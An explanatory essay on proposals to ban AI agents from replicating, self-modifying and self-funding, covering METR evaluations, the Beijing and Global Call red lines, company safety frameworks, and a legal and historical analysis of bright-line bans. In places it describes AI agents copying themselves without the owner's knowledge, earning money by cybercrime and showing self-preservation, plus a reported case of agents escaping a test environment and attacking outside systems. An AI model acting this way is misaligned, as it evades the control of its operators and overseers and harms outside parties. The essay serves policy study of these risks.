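# Banning particular powers of AI agents: replication, self-modification and self-funding

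## The three powers and the documents that would forbid them

AI agents are AI models joined to software that lets them take actions, such as running code or making payments, over many steps. Much of the debate about governing them concerns harm to others, from fraud to cyberattacks. A smaller group of proposals would let agents act on their own in most matters but forbid them to copy themselves, improve themselves, or obtain money or other resources for their own upkeep. The best-known sources of these proposals are a statement that Chinese and Western scientists signed in Beijing in March 2024 and the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began at the United Nations in September 2025. A red line here is a prohibition that applies regardless of the benefit in a particular case.

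### What an agent consists of

An agent is built around a model, which consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run a copy. A language model by itself only turns text into more text, so a developer who wants it to act adds a scaffold, a surrounding program that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four simple agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and described how the model and scaffold work together in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and a description of the available actions. The model writes out its reasoning and then an action. The scaffold extracts the action from the text and executes it, for example by running a command on a virtual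 machine or steering a text-based browser. It then adds the action and its outcome to the prompt, and the cycle repeats.

An agent physically consists of a set of files: weights, a scaffold program, and a record of instructions and past steps. Anyone with access to those files can copy or edit them. An agent that can run commands on the computer where the files are stored may have that access too, so replication and self-modification require no exotic technology.

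### Copying, improving and paying

An AI system replicates when it sets up another running copy of itself. Suppose a shop owner uses an agent to answer customers' mail. In a busy week, without the owner's knowledge, the agent rents a second server, installs its own files there and starts a copy that also answers the mail.

The three powers need four definitions because "improving itself" covers two different things. Self-modification is an agent changing its own memory, instructions, scaffold or weights. For example, a travel-booking agent that keeps choosing the wrong one of a city's two airports might write a new rule into its own instruction file. This is a mild form of self-modification, and retraining its own weights would be an extreme form.

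In successor-building, AI systems do the research and training that produce a more capable AI. The existing agent does not have to change. For example, engineers at an AI company have agents write the training code, select the data and run the tests, and some months later a different and better model comes out. If that model does the same work for its own successor, and so on, the process is usually called recursive self-improvement.

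An agent is self-funding if it obtains and spends money or computing power to keep itself running, without a person paying or deciding. For example, a translation agent that finds customers online and pays its server bill from their fees would be self-funding, but it would not be if it paid the bill with its owner's card on the owner's instructions.

### Why evaluators joined the powers together

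The idea that links these powers comes from people who test AI models for dangerous abilities. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) dates it to July 2023 and credits METR, a non-profit evaluator then known as ARC Evals. METR's name for it was "autonomous replication and adaptation". As Kinniment and colleagues defined it, a system has this capability to the extent that it can, on its own, do all of the following:

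- earn money, whether by freelance work or by cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its weights and scaffold on new machines, and improve itself;
- recognise that a strategy is failing and switch to another.

The combination matters more than any single item on the list. An agent that can copy itself will still lose its rented servers if it cannot pay for them. If it can pay but cannot copy itself, its operator can switch off the machine it runs on. Either kind of agent might also stop for good the first time an account is frozen if it cannot adapt. A system that can do everything on the list needs no one's consent to keep running. Hosting companies would still have to sell to it and customers would still have to pay it, but they would not need to know what they were dealing with.

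Kinniment and colleagues deliberately chose a definition that does not require the system to be able to steal its own weights or otherwise escape its developer's control. They wanted a measure that would still bound the risk if the weights had already leaked or been stolen, since the hard part of escaping would then already be done. They worried about scale, because once copies multiply outside human control, an assessor has to consider what the system could accomplish with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. Those copies could spend money to increase their numbers, fine-tune themselves, build themselves better scaffolds and possibly train more advanced successors. In that scenario each power strengthens the others, which is the best argument for treating them as a group.

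The team then tried its four agents on twelve tasks, each testing part of the full capability. One was the Bitcoin wallet. Others were to install an open-source model on a rented Amazon server, and to download Meta's LLaMA-7B model and fine-tune it to handle longer texts. Human overseers intercepted any action that would affect real people, and they rewrote a model's refusals because the aim was to measure ability rather than willingness. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The team judged them far from the full capability, but warned that its tests could not rule it out for the next generation of models. The agents ran on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, so these results are dated. The definition has remained useful for longer, though not everyone used it in the same form. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* reports that Anthropic's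 version put more weight on exploiting software vulnerabilities and deceiving people, and also included gathering resources and surviving without human help.

### The Beijing statement

Evaluators were already testing AI agents for replication, and within a year of METR's report a ban on it had become a political demand. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which began in October 2023, are a series of meetings between leading scientists, mainly from China and the West. The Safe AI Forum and the Beijing Academy of AI hosted the second meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. It produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which sets out a "non-exhaustive list" of five red lines.

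Under the heading "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", the signatories wrote that no AI "should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". A second sentence extends this beyond exact copies to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". The restriction therefore also covers building a successor, even one that is only as capable as the existing system. Requiring "assistance" as well as "approval" makes the rule stricter, because a person who just clicks "yes" on an agent's request has approved it but hardly assisted.

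A separate line covers power seeking: "No AI system should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence." The remaining three cover help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks that cause serious losses, and deception of designers or regulators about any of the other four. The signatories say developers should "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines.

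The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) lists 25 signatories of the Beijing text on its own page. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, signed it. So did Stuart Russell of Berkeley, former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University. The companies represented are all Chinese. Zhipu AI's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed, as did RealAI's head, Tian Tian, and ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang. No signatory is affiliated with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

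The statement has no legal force. FAR.AI, the research organisation that then ran the Safe AI Forum as a project, published an account of the meeting, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). According to this account, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials on the second day, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The account comes from the organisers, and the officials' enthusiasm does not commit them to anything.

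Later meetings built on the text without rewriting it. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the Venice meeting in September 2024, asked developers to show their national authorities that their systems would not cross red lines such as the Beijing ones. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants called for red lines that outsiders could verify. The emphasis has since shifted. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the fifth dialogue concentrated on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, with loss of control over autonomous systems among the challenges still ahead.

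### The Global Call

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is vaguer and much broader. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. Its organisers were the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society (a non-profit that works on AI governance) and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. They asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

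More than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines at its launch, according to the campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The campaign's site now reports over 300 individuals and 90 organisations. Signatories include senior staff of the large American laboratories, such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed when Transformer covered the launch in *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*.

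The same report noted that the statement does not specify the red lines. Copying and self-improvement appear only in the site's answers to frequently asked questions, where one of ten examples is a prohibition on developing and deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers credit this example to a consensus of Chinese and American scientists. They also write that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines", that scientists and diplomats will have to settle the definitions, and that the answers may not reflect every signatory's view.

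The 300 eminent signatories therefore support having red lines, but they cannot all be counted as supporters of a ban on self-replicating AI. Although many also signed the Beijing text, as Transformer observed, the others have endorsed only a deadline and a method. The example is also looser than the Beijing line it draws on. The word "significantly" exempts small improvements, and the example omits "assistance", so a human could authorise a copy and take no further part in making it.

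The closest heads of government have come so far to responding to the deadline is a non-binding appeal by 22 political leaders in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the appeal specifies no technical thresholds.

### The missing ban on self-funding

Neither document names self-funding, which is odd because the idea came from METR's 2023 list, where making money is the first item. The closest provision is the Beijing line on power seeking, which forbids an AI to increase its power "unduly", and it fits poorly. An agent that earns just enough each month to cover its server bill arguably does not increase its power. It does stop depending on people who might refuse to keep paying, but the wording does not clearly cover that.

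Several later texts are more specific about the other powers. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, has more than 900 individual signatories, including Bengio and the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon. Under the heading "No Reckless Architectures", it rules out designs that let an AI system "self-replicate", "autonomously self-improve", resist being shut down, or take control of weapons of mass destruction. Its ban on replication is stricter than the Beijing line because it has no exception for human approval. It does not mention money. A separate clause against legal personhood for AI would presumably keep an agent from owning an account in its own name, but the agent could still spend from someone else's.

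The clause on architectures seems popular. In a poll of 1,004 likely American voters that accompanied *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 76% agreed with the clause. But the question combined replication with control of weapons of mass destruction, so it is hard to know how many respondents had a view on copying software.

The nearest thing to a ban on self-funding is in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on a closed session of 76 experts from 16 countries, held in London in December 2025. Participants discussed a red line that would keep advanced models away from the hardware that hosts them and from "large financial or cloud compute services", to limit their ability to acquire money on their own. This would restrict access to financial services regardless of who benefits, so it would also stop an agent from paying its owner's suppliers through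 a bank, but it might not stop an agent from supporting itself with small payments through minor services. The Future Society notes that the ideas in the report drew notable support but were not a consensus. Participants also discussed an outright ban on models that update their own weights in real time. This is narrower than a ban on self-modification as defined above, since it doesn't cover changes to memory, instructions or scaffold.

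In 2026, attention has gone mostly to successor-building. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), from July, opposes fully automated recursive self-improvement unless someone can monitor the systems and halt them if necessary. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), from September, urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement. Two of the Global Call's organisers, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, joined the statement, although the campaign they launched a year earlier had endorsed no particular red line.

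### Four positions on the bans

Opinion on such bans divides roughly four ways. Defenders of absolute bans hold that a few powers are so hard to take back once an agent has used them that no benefit in a particular case should justify an exception. Others would rather measure what systems can do and require safeguards, review or a halt at set levels of capability, as the large AI companies' own safety policies do. A third group doubts that copying, updating or paying is the right target, since ordinary software does these things every day and the harm lies in what people and systems then do with them. A fourth group thinks the bans are too narrow, because an agent that kept all its other freedoms could do great damage without copying itself or earning money.

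## The case for absolute bans, and the tests a forbidden power should meet

Defenders of absolute bans argue that a general-purpose AI system can go wrong in so many ways that nobody can easily define safe behaviour. Stuart Russell, one of the Beijing signatories, told reporters in Hong Kong in January 2025 that people can still list some things they "definitely don't want the systems to do" (Gu, 2025, *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety*).

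Russell and eight other members of a World Economic Forum council developed the idea in the Forum's *AI red lines*. They separate harmful uses of AI from harmful behaviour by AI. The law can punish a person after they use AI for illegal surveillance, but if an agent spies through a webcam to help it finish an errand, the fault lies in the product, and regulators often require dangerous products to meet design standards before sale. A behavioural red line therefore applies even when a user asks the system to cross it. "No self-replication" comes first among the group's nine examples, ahead of breaking into computers and advising on weapons of mass destruction. But Russell and his colleagues stress that they do not necessarily advocate regulating every line they list, so their article supports the use of behavioural red lines more firmly than it supports a ban on self-replication.

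### Why a penalty would not be enough

The usual alternative to a ban is a penalty after the event. Proponents of bans accept that fines, liability and prison sentences can deal with some AI harms, but they think penalties cannot deter behaviour that ends in an irreversible loss of human control. This is the central argument of *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site that supports the Global Call. Penalties work on someone who expects to get caught and has something to lose. A company cannot pay more than it owns, and a judgment against it does not switch off copies of an agent already running on machines that nobody can find. Pillay reports in *The time for AI self-regulation is over* that Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, who directs the French Center for AI Safety, has also warned that remedies after the fact may come too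 late.

The Future Society reported that participants at the London session in December 2025 worried that the chance to intervene could disappear quickly once a system can deceive people, hide its aims and keep itself running. They also feared that a sudden jump in capability would leave no time for the safety reviews that regulators of aircraft or power stations rely on.

Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, put the claim most strongly. In November 2026 he wrote that most experts expect people to lose the ability to monitor, understand or control AI systems that autonomously improve themselves or build their successors. The institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) cites no survey for "most experts" and is a campaign text aimed at one company, so it is better evidence of the campaigners'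 views than of the field's.

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that developers can be slow to notice trouble. According to the National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself*, more than 1,200 agents broke out of a developer's test environment, coordinated on a makeshift message board and attacked outside systems to pass a test. The developer detected nothing until another AI company, one of the targets, began tracking the attack. This is a good reason to doubt any scheme that depends on a quick reaction. It is much weaker evidence that a loss of control is permanent, since this attack ended.

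### What a ban would cost, and whether rivals would accept it

Irreversible harm would not justify banning something everybody needs, but proponents reply that the proposed bans are narrow. Pillay says the Global Call seeks prohibitions on the most severe risks rather than a blanket moratorium. Most of the proposed wordings also let a human authorise the act, so they would be an obstacle only when an agent had to copy or improve itself and nobody was available to approve it.

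The campaigners have not measured how much benefit would be lost to a ban. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about red lines for autonomous research, and one of them warned that lines drawn too early could handicap beneficial development. Some campaigners seem to accept that a ban could prevent something valuable. The AI Safety Connect statement would limit recursive self-improvement only "until it can be done safely", which is not an absolute ban because developers might one day meet that condition.

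The proponents' case also depends on rival states agreeing. The Beijing signatories pointed to the Cold War, when scientific and governmental coordination "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe", as quoted in DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024). The reasoning is that governments that distrust each other on nearly everything can still agree on minimum limits, provided each believes that an out-of-control AI system would hurt its own country too. A government that believes this has a reason to abstain even if it suspects the other side of cheating.

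Governments have made some movement in that direction. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, 27 countries and the European Union recognised that severe risks could come from "autonomous replication and adaptation" without explicit human approval, though China did not sign. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* reproduces the passage. More recently, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked nations to "draw a line in the sand" on human control of AI, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. He proposed the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems, but it does not specify which acts would breach it.

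Participants in the London session were less hopeful. They thought any universal line on loss of control would first require coordination between the United States and China, which would be hard to obtain in the present climate. The Future Society reports that they also expected governments and companies to plead national security and pass off superficial human oversight as compliance.

### Proof before release

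The proponents' most demanding proposal is to put the burden of proof on developers. Russell wrote, in a statement on US senator Chuck Schumer's website, that developers should have to demonstrate safety rigorously to regulators. The World Economic Forum group suggests that developers could do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Nuclear regulation works similarly. An operator must show that a reactor has an extremely low probability of failure before starting it, and the regulator does not relax this requirement because the operator does not yet know how to meet it.

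*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* argues that the developers of many of today's systems based on language models probably cannot show anything comparable. Researchers do not understand the inner workings of these models well enough to make quantitative promises about them. The models also learn by imitating people, and an accurate imitation may include attempts at self-preservation. A few thousand successful tests would prove little, because attackers search for a prompt that defeats a safeguard.

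If a regulator demanded proof that a model will never copy itself, and no developer could supply it, the regulator would have to keep every such model off the market, including those that only answer customers' mail. A ban described as narrow would then amount to a moratorium. The difficulty is partly deliberate, because Russell and his colleagues want red lines that developers cannot satisfy with a simple output filter, so that the rules push the industry towards better engineering. A regulator could avoid the blanket effect by accepting proof about an agent's surroundings, such as proof that the agent has no access to its own weights and so cannot copy them, whatever the model writes. Proponents would have to say whether they would accept that as compliance, since it doesn't show how the model would behave elsewhere.

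Zeng, Guan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, give another reason to impose limits from outside the AI system. Much safety research tries to give AI systems good values, but those values protect people only as long as they work. Zeng and colleagues see red lines as a fail-safe for when those internal mechanisms fail. They describe a disaster in three stages: a triggering event, a failure of the AI system, and escalation to a catastrophe. Red lines can filter out triggers, help people react faster to a failure, or put obstacles between the failure and the catastrophe.

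Zeng and colleagues also criticise the Beijing red lines as "somewhat ad hoc", because no theory explains why the list contains those five. They propose four replacements, against bypassing human oversight, helping anyone to act on whole populations without consent, changing the operating rules of infrastructure, and conducting independent research into technologies that do not benefit humanity. They place the Beijing line on replication and improvement under the last. The theory is tidier, but the new line is harder to check. An inspector can check whether a second copy of an agent is running, but applying the new line would require the inspector to judge what benefits humanity, which Zeng and colleagues concede needs further clarification.

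### Rules and standards

Lawyers would call "no copying" a rule and "no research that fails to benefit humanity" a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards, as with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Rules usually take more work to create, because someone has to study the problem first. Standards take more work to use, because drivers have to guess what a court will think reasonable and the court has to work it out for each driver. People are also more likely to comply with a rule, because they can easily find out what it requires.

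*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats how precise or blunt a law is as a separate question from when its content is decided. Lawmakers could write a very detailed rule that forbids agents to copy themselves except, for example, to make backups on the operator's own machines or to add copies during a surge in demand. But every exception takes research and gives people a loophole to argue about, so in practice lawmakers keep many rules simple and accept that those rules will forbid some harmless acts.

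Proponents also argue that bans hold up better under pressure than case-by-case review. A reviewer who judges every case on its merits hears mostly from the applicant, who knows the system better and may be losing money with each week of delay. A simple rule leaves less to argue about. A former researcher at a leading AI company described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", as quoted in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*.

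An example with invented figures shows when a rule is the better choice. Suppose that over several years agents would make 1,000 unsupervised copies of themselves if the law let them. Ten would be dangerous and 990 harmless, and each harmless copy would be worth $10,000 to its operator. A rule forbids all 1,000. Under a standard, a reviewer examines each proposed copy at a cost of $4,000, allows all the harmless ones and stops nine of the ten dangerous ones. H is the harm done by a dangerous copy that gets through.

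| Cost | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the law | $2.0 million | $0.5 million |
| Deciding 1,000 cases | $0.1 million | $4.0 million |
| Harmless copies lost | $9.9 million | none |
| Dangerous copies let through | none | H |
| Total | $12.0 million | $4.5 million + H |

The rule is cheaper than the original standard if H is above $7.5 million. If the reviewers give way under pressure and pass three dangerous copies instead of one, that threshold falls to $2.5 million. If instead each harmless copy is worth $100,000, the rule costs $101.1 million and the threshold rises to $96.6 million.

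So far everybody has obeyed the rule, which is unrealistic. Let r be the number of dangerous copies that agents make in spite of the rule, and s the number that get through under the standard. With harmless copies back at $10,000 each, the rule wins only if

(s − r) × H > $7.5 million.

If H is a trillion dollars, a rule that lowers the expected number of dangerous copies by just one in 100,000 is worth having, which is why proponents emphasize catastrophe. But the difference s − r matters as much as H. If the rule stops no more dangerous copies than the standard would, s − r is zero, and the rule is not the better choice however large H is. Someone who believes that AI could kill everybody still has to show that a ban would prevent more dangerous copies than case-by-case review would.

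Administrative costs alone would often favour a standard, applied case by case, over a rule such as an absolute ban. *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* (Posner, 1997) summarises the simplest version of Kaplow's model, in which lawmakers compare the one-time cost of researching a rule with the cost of judging the accidents they expect. If accidents will be rare, they should write a standard. Catastrophes are rare, so the case for a rule has to rest on the harm done when a case-by-case judgment is wrong.

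Posner doubts that lawmakers can use such a model. They would need to know, among other things, the cost of writing the law, the probability of accidents with and without legal advice, and the price of that advice. If they held hearings thorough enough to find all this out, they would also learn enough to write the rule. If they held narrower hearings, they would first have to decide whether those were worth their cost, and that decision would raise the same problem again, without end. He accepts that models can draw attention to the right variables, but says that real legislatures mostly imitate earlier laws. For both reasons, it makes sense to turn the variables into questions that someone can answer roughly, and then to try them on earlier bans.

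### Seven tests for a bright line

A bright line is a rule so simple that people can see at once whether someone has crossed it. The example suggests seven tests for a power that lawmakers are considering banning this way.

1. Is the harm grave, and impossible to undo? If people can repair the damage or compensate for it, penalties may be enough.
2. Would the ban cost little of lawful value? In the example, the harmless copies made up most of the rule's cost.
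3. Would two inspectors with the same evidence agree on whether someone had broken the rule? If they would not, each case needs a judgment, and the rule has turned into a standard.
4. Can somebody detect a breach, or the preparations for one, before the harm occurs?
5. Is there a responsible person or company? An agent has no savings of its own to forfeit and cannot go to prison, so a penalty has to reach a human being.
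6. Are there few substitute routes, meaning permitted ways to the same harmful result? A ban achieves little if the danger moves next door.
7. Would a rival who cheated gain only a little? If the gain is large, each side will suspect the other and prepare to cheat first.

The questions about detection, responsibility, substitute routes and rivals all concern r, the number of dangerous cases that happen despite the rule. The question about inspectors does too, because enforcers rarely win cases over a rule that nobody can interpret.

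The World Economic Forum group has a shorter list of tests: clarity, obvious unacceptability and universality. Clarity is close to asking whether two inspectors would agree, and obvious unacceptability covers much of the question about harm. Universality means that a line applies in the same way across places and times. That describes a ban that has already succeeded, so the question about rivals is more useful when deciding whether to attempt one. The list omits substitute routes. It also has no separate question about lawful value, perhaps because the group was thinking of acts such as defamation and hacking that few people would defend.

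*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* offers a procedure for defining a forbidden power. Policymakers name one case that is clearly acceptable and one that is clearly not, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them. The essay applies this procedure to power seeking, which it defines roughly as an action that leaves the AI system substantially more able to achieve its goals later. This is still too broad, since an agent that downloads a good manual might meet the definition. According to the essay, self-replication seems easier to define because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes.

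### Three earlier bans

Human reproductive cloning became a realistic possibility in February 1997, when Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. Many countries have since banned it. The ban does well on most of the tests. Almost nobody needs a cloned child, a doctor who produced one could lose their licence, and no state would gain an advantage over another by producing one. The harm to the child is grave, given how often animal cloning ends in death or deformity, but it would not spread through society. Two inspectors would agree on whether a doctor had placed a cloned embryo in a womb. The ban is weakest on early detection, because such a pregnancy looks like any other from the outside.

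Even so, governments failed to agree on a treaty, because some also wanted to outlaw cloning embryos for research with real medical value and others refused. In 2005 the UN General Assembly instead passed a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone, and a company that claimed to have done so in 2002 gave no evidence. It is hard to tell how much credit the bans deserve. The US Congress has never passed one, and no clone has appeared in the United States either, although several states have bans and the Food and Drug Administration claims authority over any attempt. Technical difficulty and lack of demand may be the main reasons for the absence of confirmed clones.

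The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the more sobering case. The harm is as grave as any on the list, since epidemics can cross borders. The treaty restricts little legitimate work because it forbids only agents and quantities without a justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". That exemption makes breaches hard to establish, because the same fermenter can make vaccine or anthrax and inspectors could disagree about its purpose. The treaty also has no verification system. States spent years negotiating one, but the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

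The Soviet Union helped to found the Biological Weapons Convention and then committed the worst known breach of it, running an enormous secret weapons programme for nearly twenty years, partly inside a nominally civilian agency called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Moscow admitted the military cause only in 1992. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, when it already had nuclear ones and saw little military use for germs. Soviet leaders evidently thought they had more to gain by cheating. The convention has still had some effect. More than 180 states belong to it, and no government openly claims a right to such weapons.

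Some participants in the London session wanted to build on this treaty. According to The Future Society, they suggested that courts could extend existing conventions on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons to cover help from AI, which would avoid negotiating a new and perhaps weaker text. Many participants also warned that red lines risk becoming purely symbolic without technical verification, and the convention's history supports that warning.

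States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, in a protocol to an existing convention on inhumane weapons. The blindness these weapons cause is grave and irreversible for the victim, but it does not threaten whole societies. Armies gave up very little, because they kept their laser range finders and target designators. The ban covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, so it depends on the designer's intention, and inspectors might disagree about a borderline device. The protocol also has no inspection system. It leaves substitutes available, because a laser aimed at an enemy's optical equipment can blind the person behind it, and the protocol exempts such incidental blinding. But commanders and manufacturers can be held responsible for a breach, and an army that already has rifles gains little by blinding its enemy.

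The ban on blinding lasers came before the weapon had spread. A Chinese state company had a portable blinding laser on the market in 1995, and the Pentagon cancelled one of its own laser weapons that autumn. Both countries later joined the protocol. No army has openly fielded such a weapon since.

| Test | Reproductive cloning | Biological weapons | Blinding lasers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave, irreversible harm | For the child | Yes | For the victim |
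| Little lawful value lost | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inspectors would agree | Yes | Often not | Not in borderline cases |
| Detection before harm | Weak | No | No |
| Someone to hold responsible | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Few substitute routes | Yes | No | No |
| Small gain for a cheat | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Outcome | No confirmed clone | Large secret breach | Not openly fielded |

None of the three bans came with a reliable way to detect a breach before it did harm. Two of them held, but hardly anybody wanted what they prohibited. The third prohibited something a major power did want, and that power broke it on a large scale. Three cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that states can do without inspectors as long as the temptation is small. When the temptation is large, a ban without a checkable definition and some means of detection will probably restrain only those who would have refrained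 anyway.

### Can the tests be fitted to any conclusion?

A sceptic could say that seven unweighted tests will support whatever their user already believes. An opponent of a ban can point to a test it fails, a supporter can count the ones it passes, and all three precedents above were chosen with the benefit of hindsight. The objection has some merit, because nobody can measure "little lawful value", and the entries in the table are judgments that a historian of arms control might dispute.

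The arithmetic limits this freedom, because the seven tests can't simply be added up. A supporter cannot make up for easy substitute routes by describing the harm as worse, because if the danger moves to a permitted route, s − r shrinks towards zero and so does its product with H. Showing that some breaches would go unnoticed is not enough to defeat a ban. An opponent has to show that about as many dangerous cases would get through as under case-by-case review, where reviewers miss some too.

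The tests should also account for a ban that failed. In the 1930s the naval powers agreed that, with narrow exceptions, a submarine must not sink a merchant ship before putting the crew and passengers in a place of safety. The harm was grave, the definition was fairly clear, and every submarine had a commander who could be held responsible for a breach. But a submarine that surfaced to give warning exposed itself to attack, so a navy gained a large advantage by breaking the rule. Germany accepted the rule in 1936 and abandoned it soon after war broke out in 1939. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan on the day of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Anyone applying the tests in 1936 would have had good reason to expect this, because the rule did so badly on the test of how much a violator stands to gain.

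The greatest remaining discretion is in how the power is worded. A supporter who finds that "no copying" forbids too many useful things can redraft it as "no copying for the purpose of escaping control", which forbids almost nothing useful. But the new wording depends on purpose, as the Biological Weapons Convention does, so two inspectors looking at the same server may no longer agree. Returning to a wording plain enough for anyone to apply would again forbid harmless copying. Anyone applying the seven tests fairly therefore has to fix one wording first and keep it for all of them.

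## The case for thresholds and waiting periods instead of bans

Most frontier AI companies would rather tie safeguards to measured levels of capability than ban particular powers. They would halt only if a system reached a level before the safeguards for that level were ready. Under this approach, an agent may help build better AI as long as its developer can show that the danger is under control.

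The main argument for thresholds over bans is that a ban treats a wide range of activities as one. AI companies have for years used models to speed up the arithmetic on their chips and to write code that filters training data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which builds the next, with no human intervening in the process or understanding it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described this range in an essay of 30 November 2026, and *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the passage at length. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to reach that extreme, which he calls "full RSI", for recursive self-improvement. A ban on using AI to improve AI would also cover the filtering code, while a ban on the extreme alone would require somebody to define where it begins.

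The developers also think stopping would do too much harm. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI's benefits are large, and he believes safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

### The Seoul commitments and the company frameworks

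At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a framework setting thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without further safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, whose chief executive had signed the Beijing red lines two months earlier. The commitments are voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds.

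The table compares three of the resulting frameworks on AI research, which is where they now deal with self-improvement.

| Framework | Level of ability | Duty | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | High: as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Tighter security | A subject for research, with no level or duty |
| | Critical: fully automated AI research, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | |
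| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Acceleration: the model has substantially sped up AI progress | Tighter security and a review of the safety case | A level of its own in May 2024, dropped in February 2025 |
| | Automation: the model could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The same review, with stricter security | |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.0, February 2026) | The model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, in AI among other fields | Public reports on the risk; a pause only in narrow circumstances | A trigger in 2023, a "checkpoint" from October 2024, no separate threshold now |

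Google DeepMind's acceleration level depends on what a model has already done, which is easier to check than a forecast but means the level is reached only once the acceleration is under way. The companies' levels differ more in what they require than in what triggers them. Only OpenAI's Critical level plainly requires the company to halt, and even that requirement ends once the company has written down suitable safeguards.

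Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have all downgraded replication. Google DeepMind's first framework had a level for a model that could acquire resources on its own and use them to run extra copies of itself on rented hardware. That level covered self-funding as well as copying. Under Anthropic's first policy, early signs of self-replication were a reason for stricter safeguards, while its later checkpoint only prompted more testing. OpenAI tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. In April 2025, it did not think replication met all of those conditions yet.

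A developer could defend this by arguing that any agent able to survive on its own would first reach the threshold for research or for hacking. That may be true of METR's full list of abilities, which includes earning money and adapting to failure, but it is doubtful for copying alone. Moving files to another computer and starting a program takes much less skill than AI research, so an agent could become able to copy itself before it reaches the research threshold.

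### Two thresholds that OpenAI's models have reached

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) covers a large model, Astra, and a lighter one, Sol. It describes Astra as the "first externally released model to meet the High threshold for AI Self-Improvement", as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi. Sol did not meet that threshold. Astra's rating fits OpenAI's figures on its own research. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone in October, up from 23% in March.

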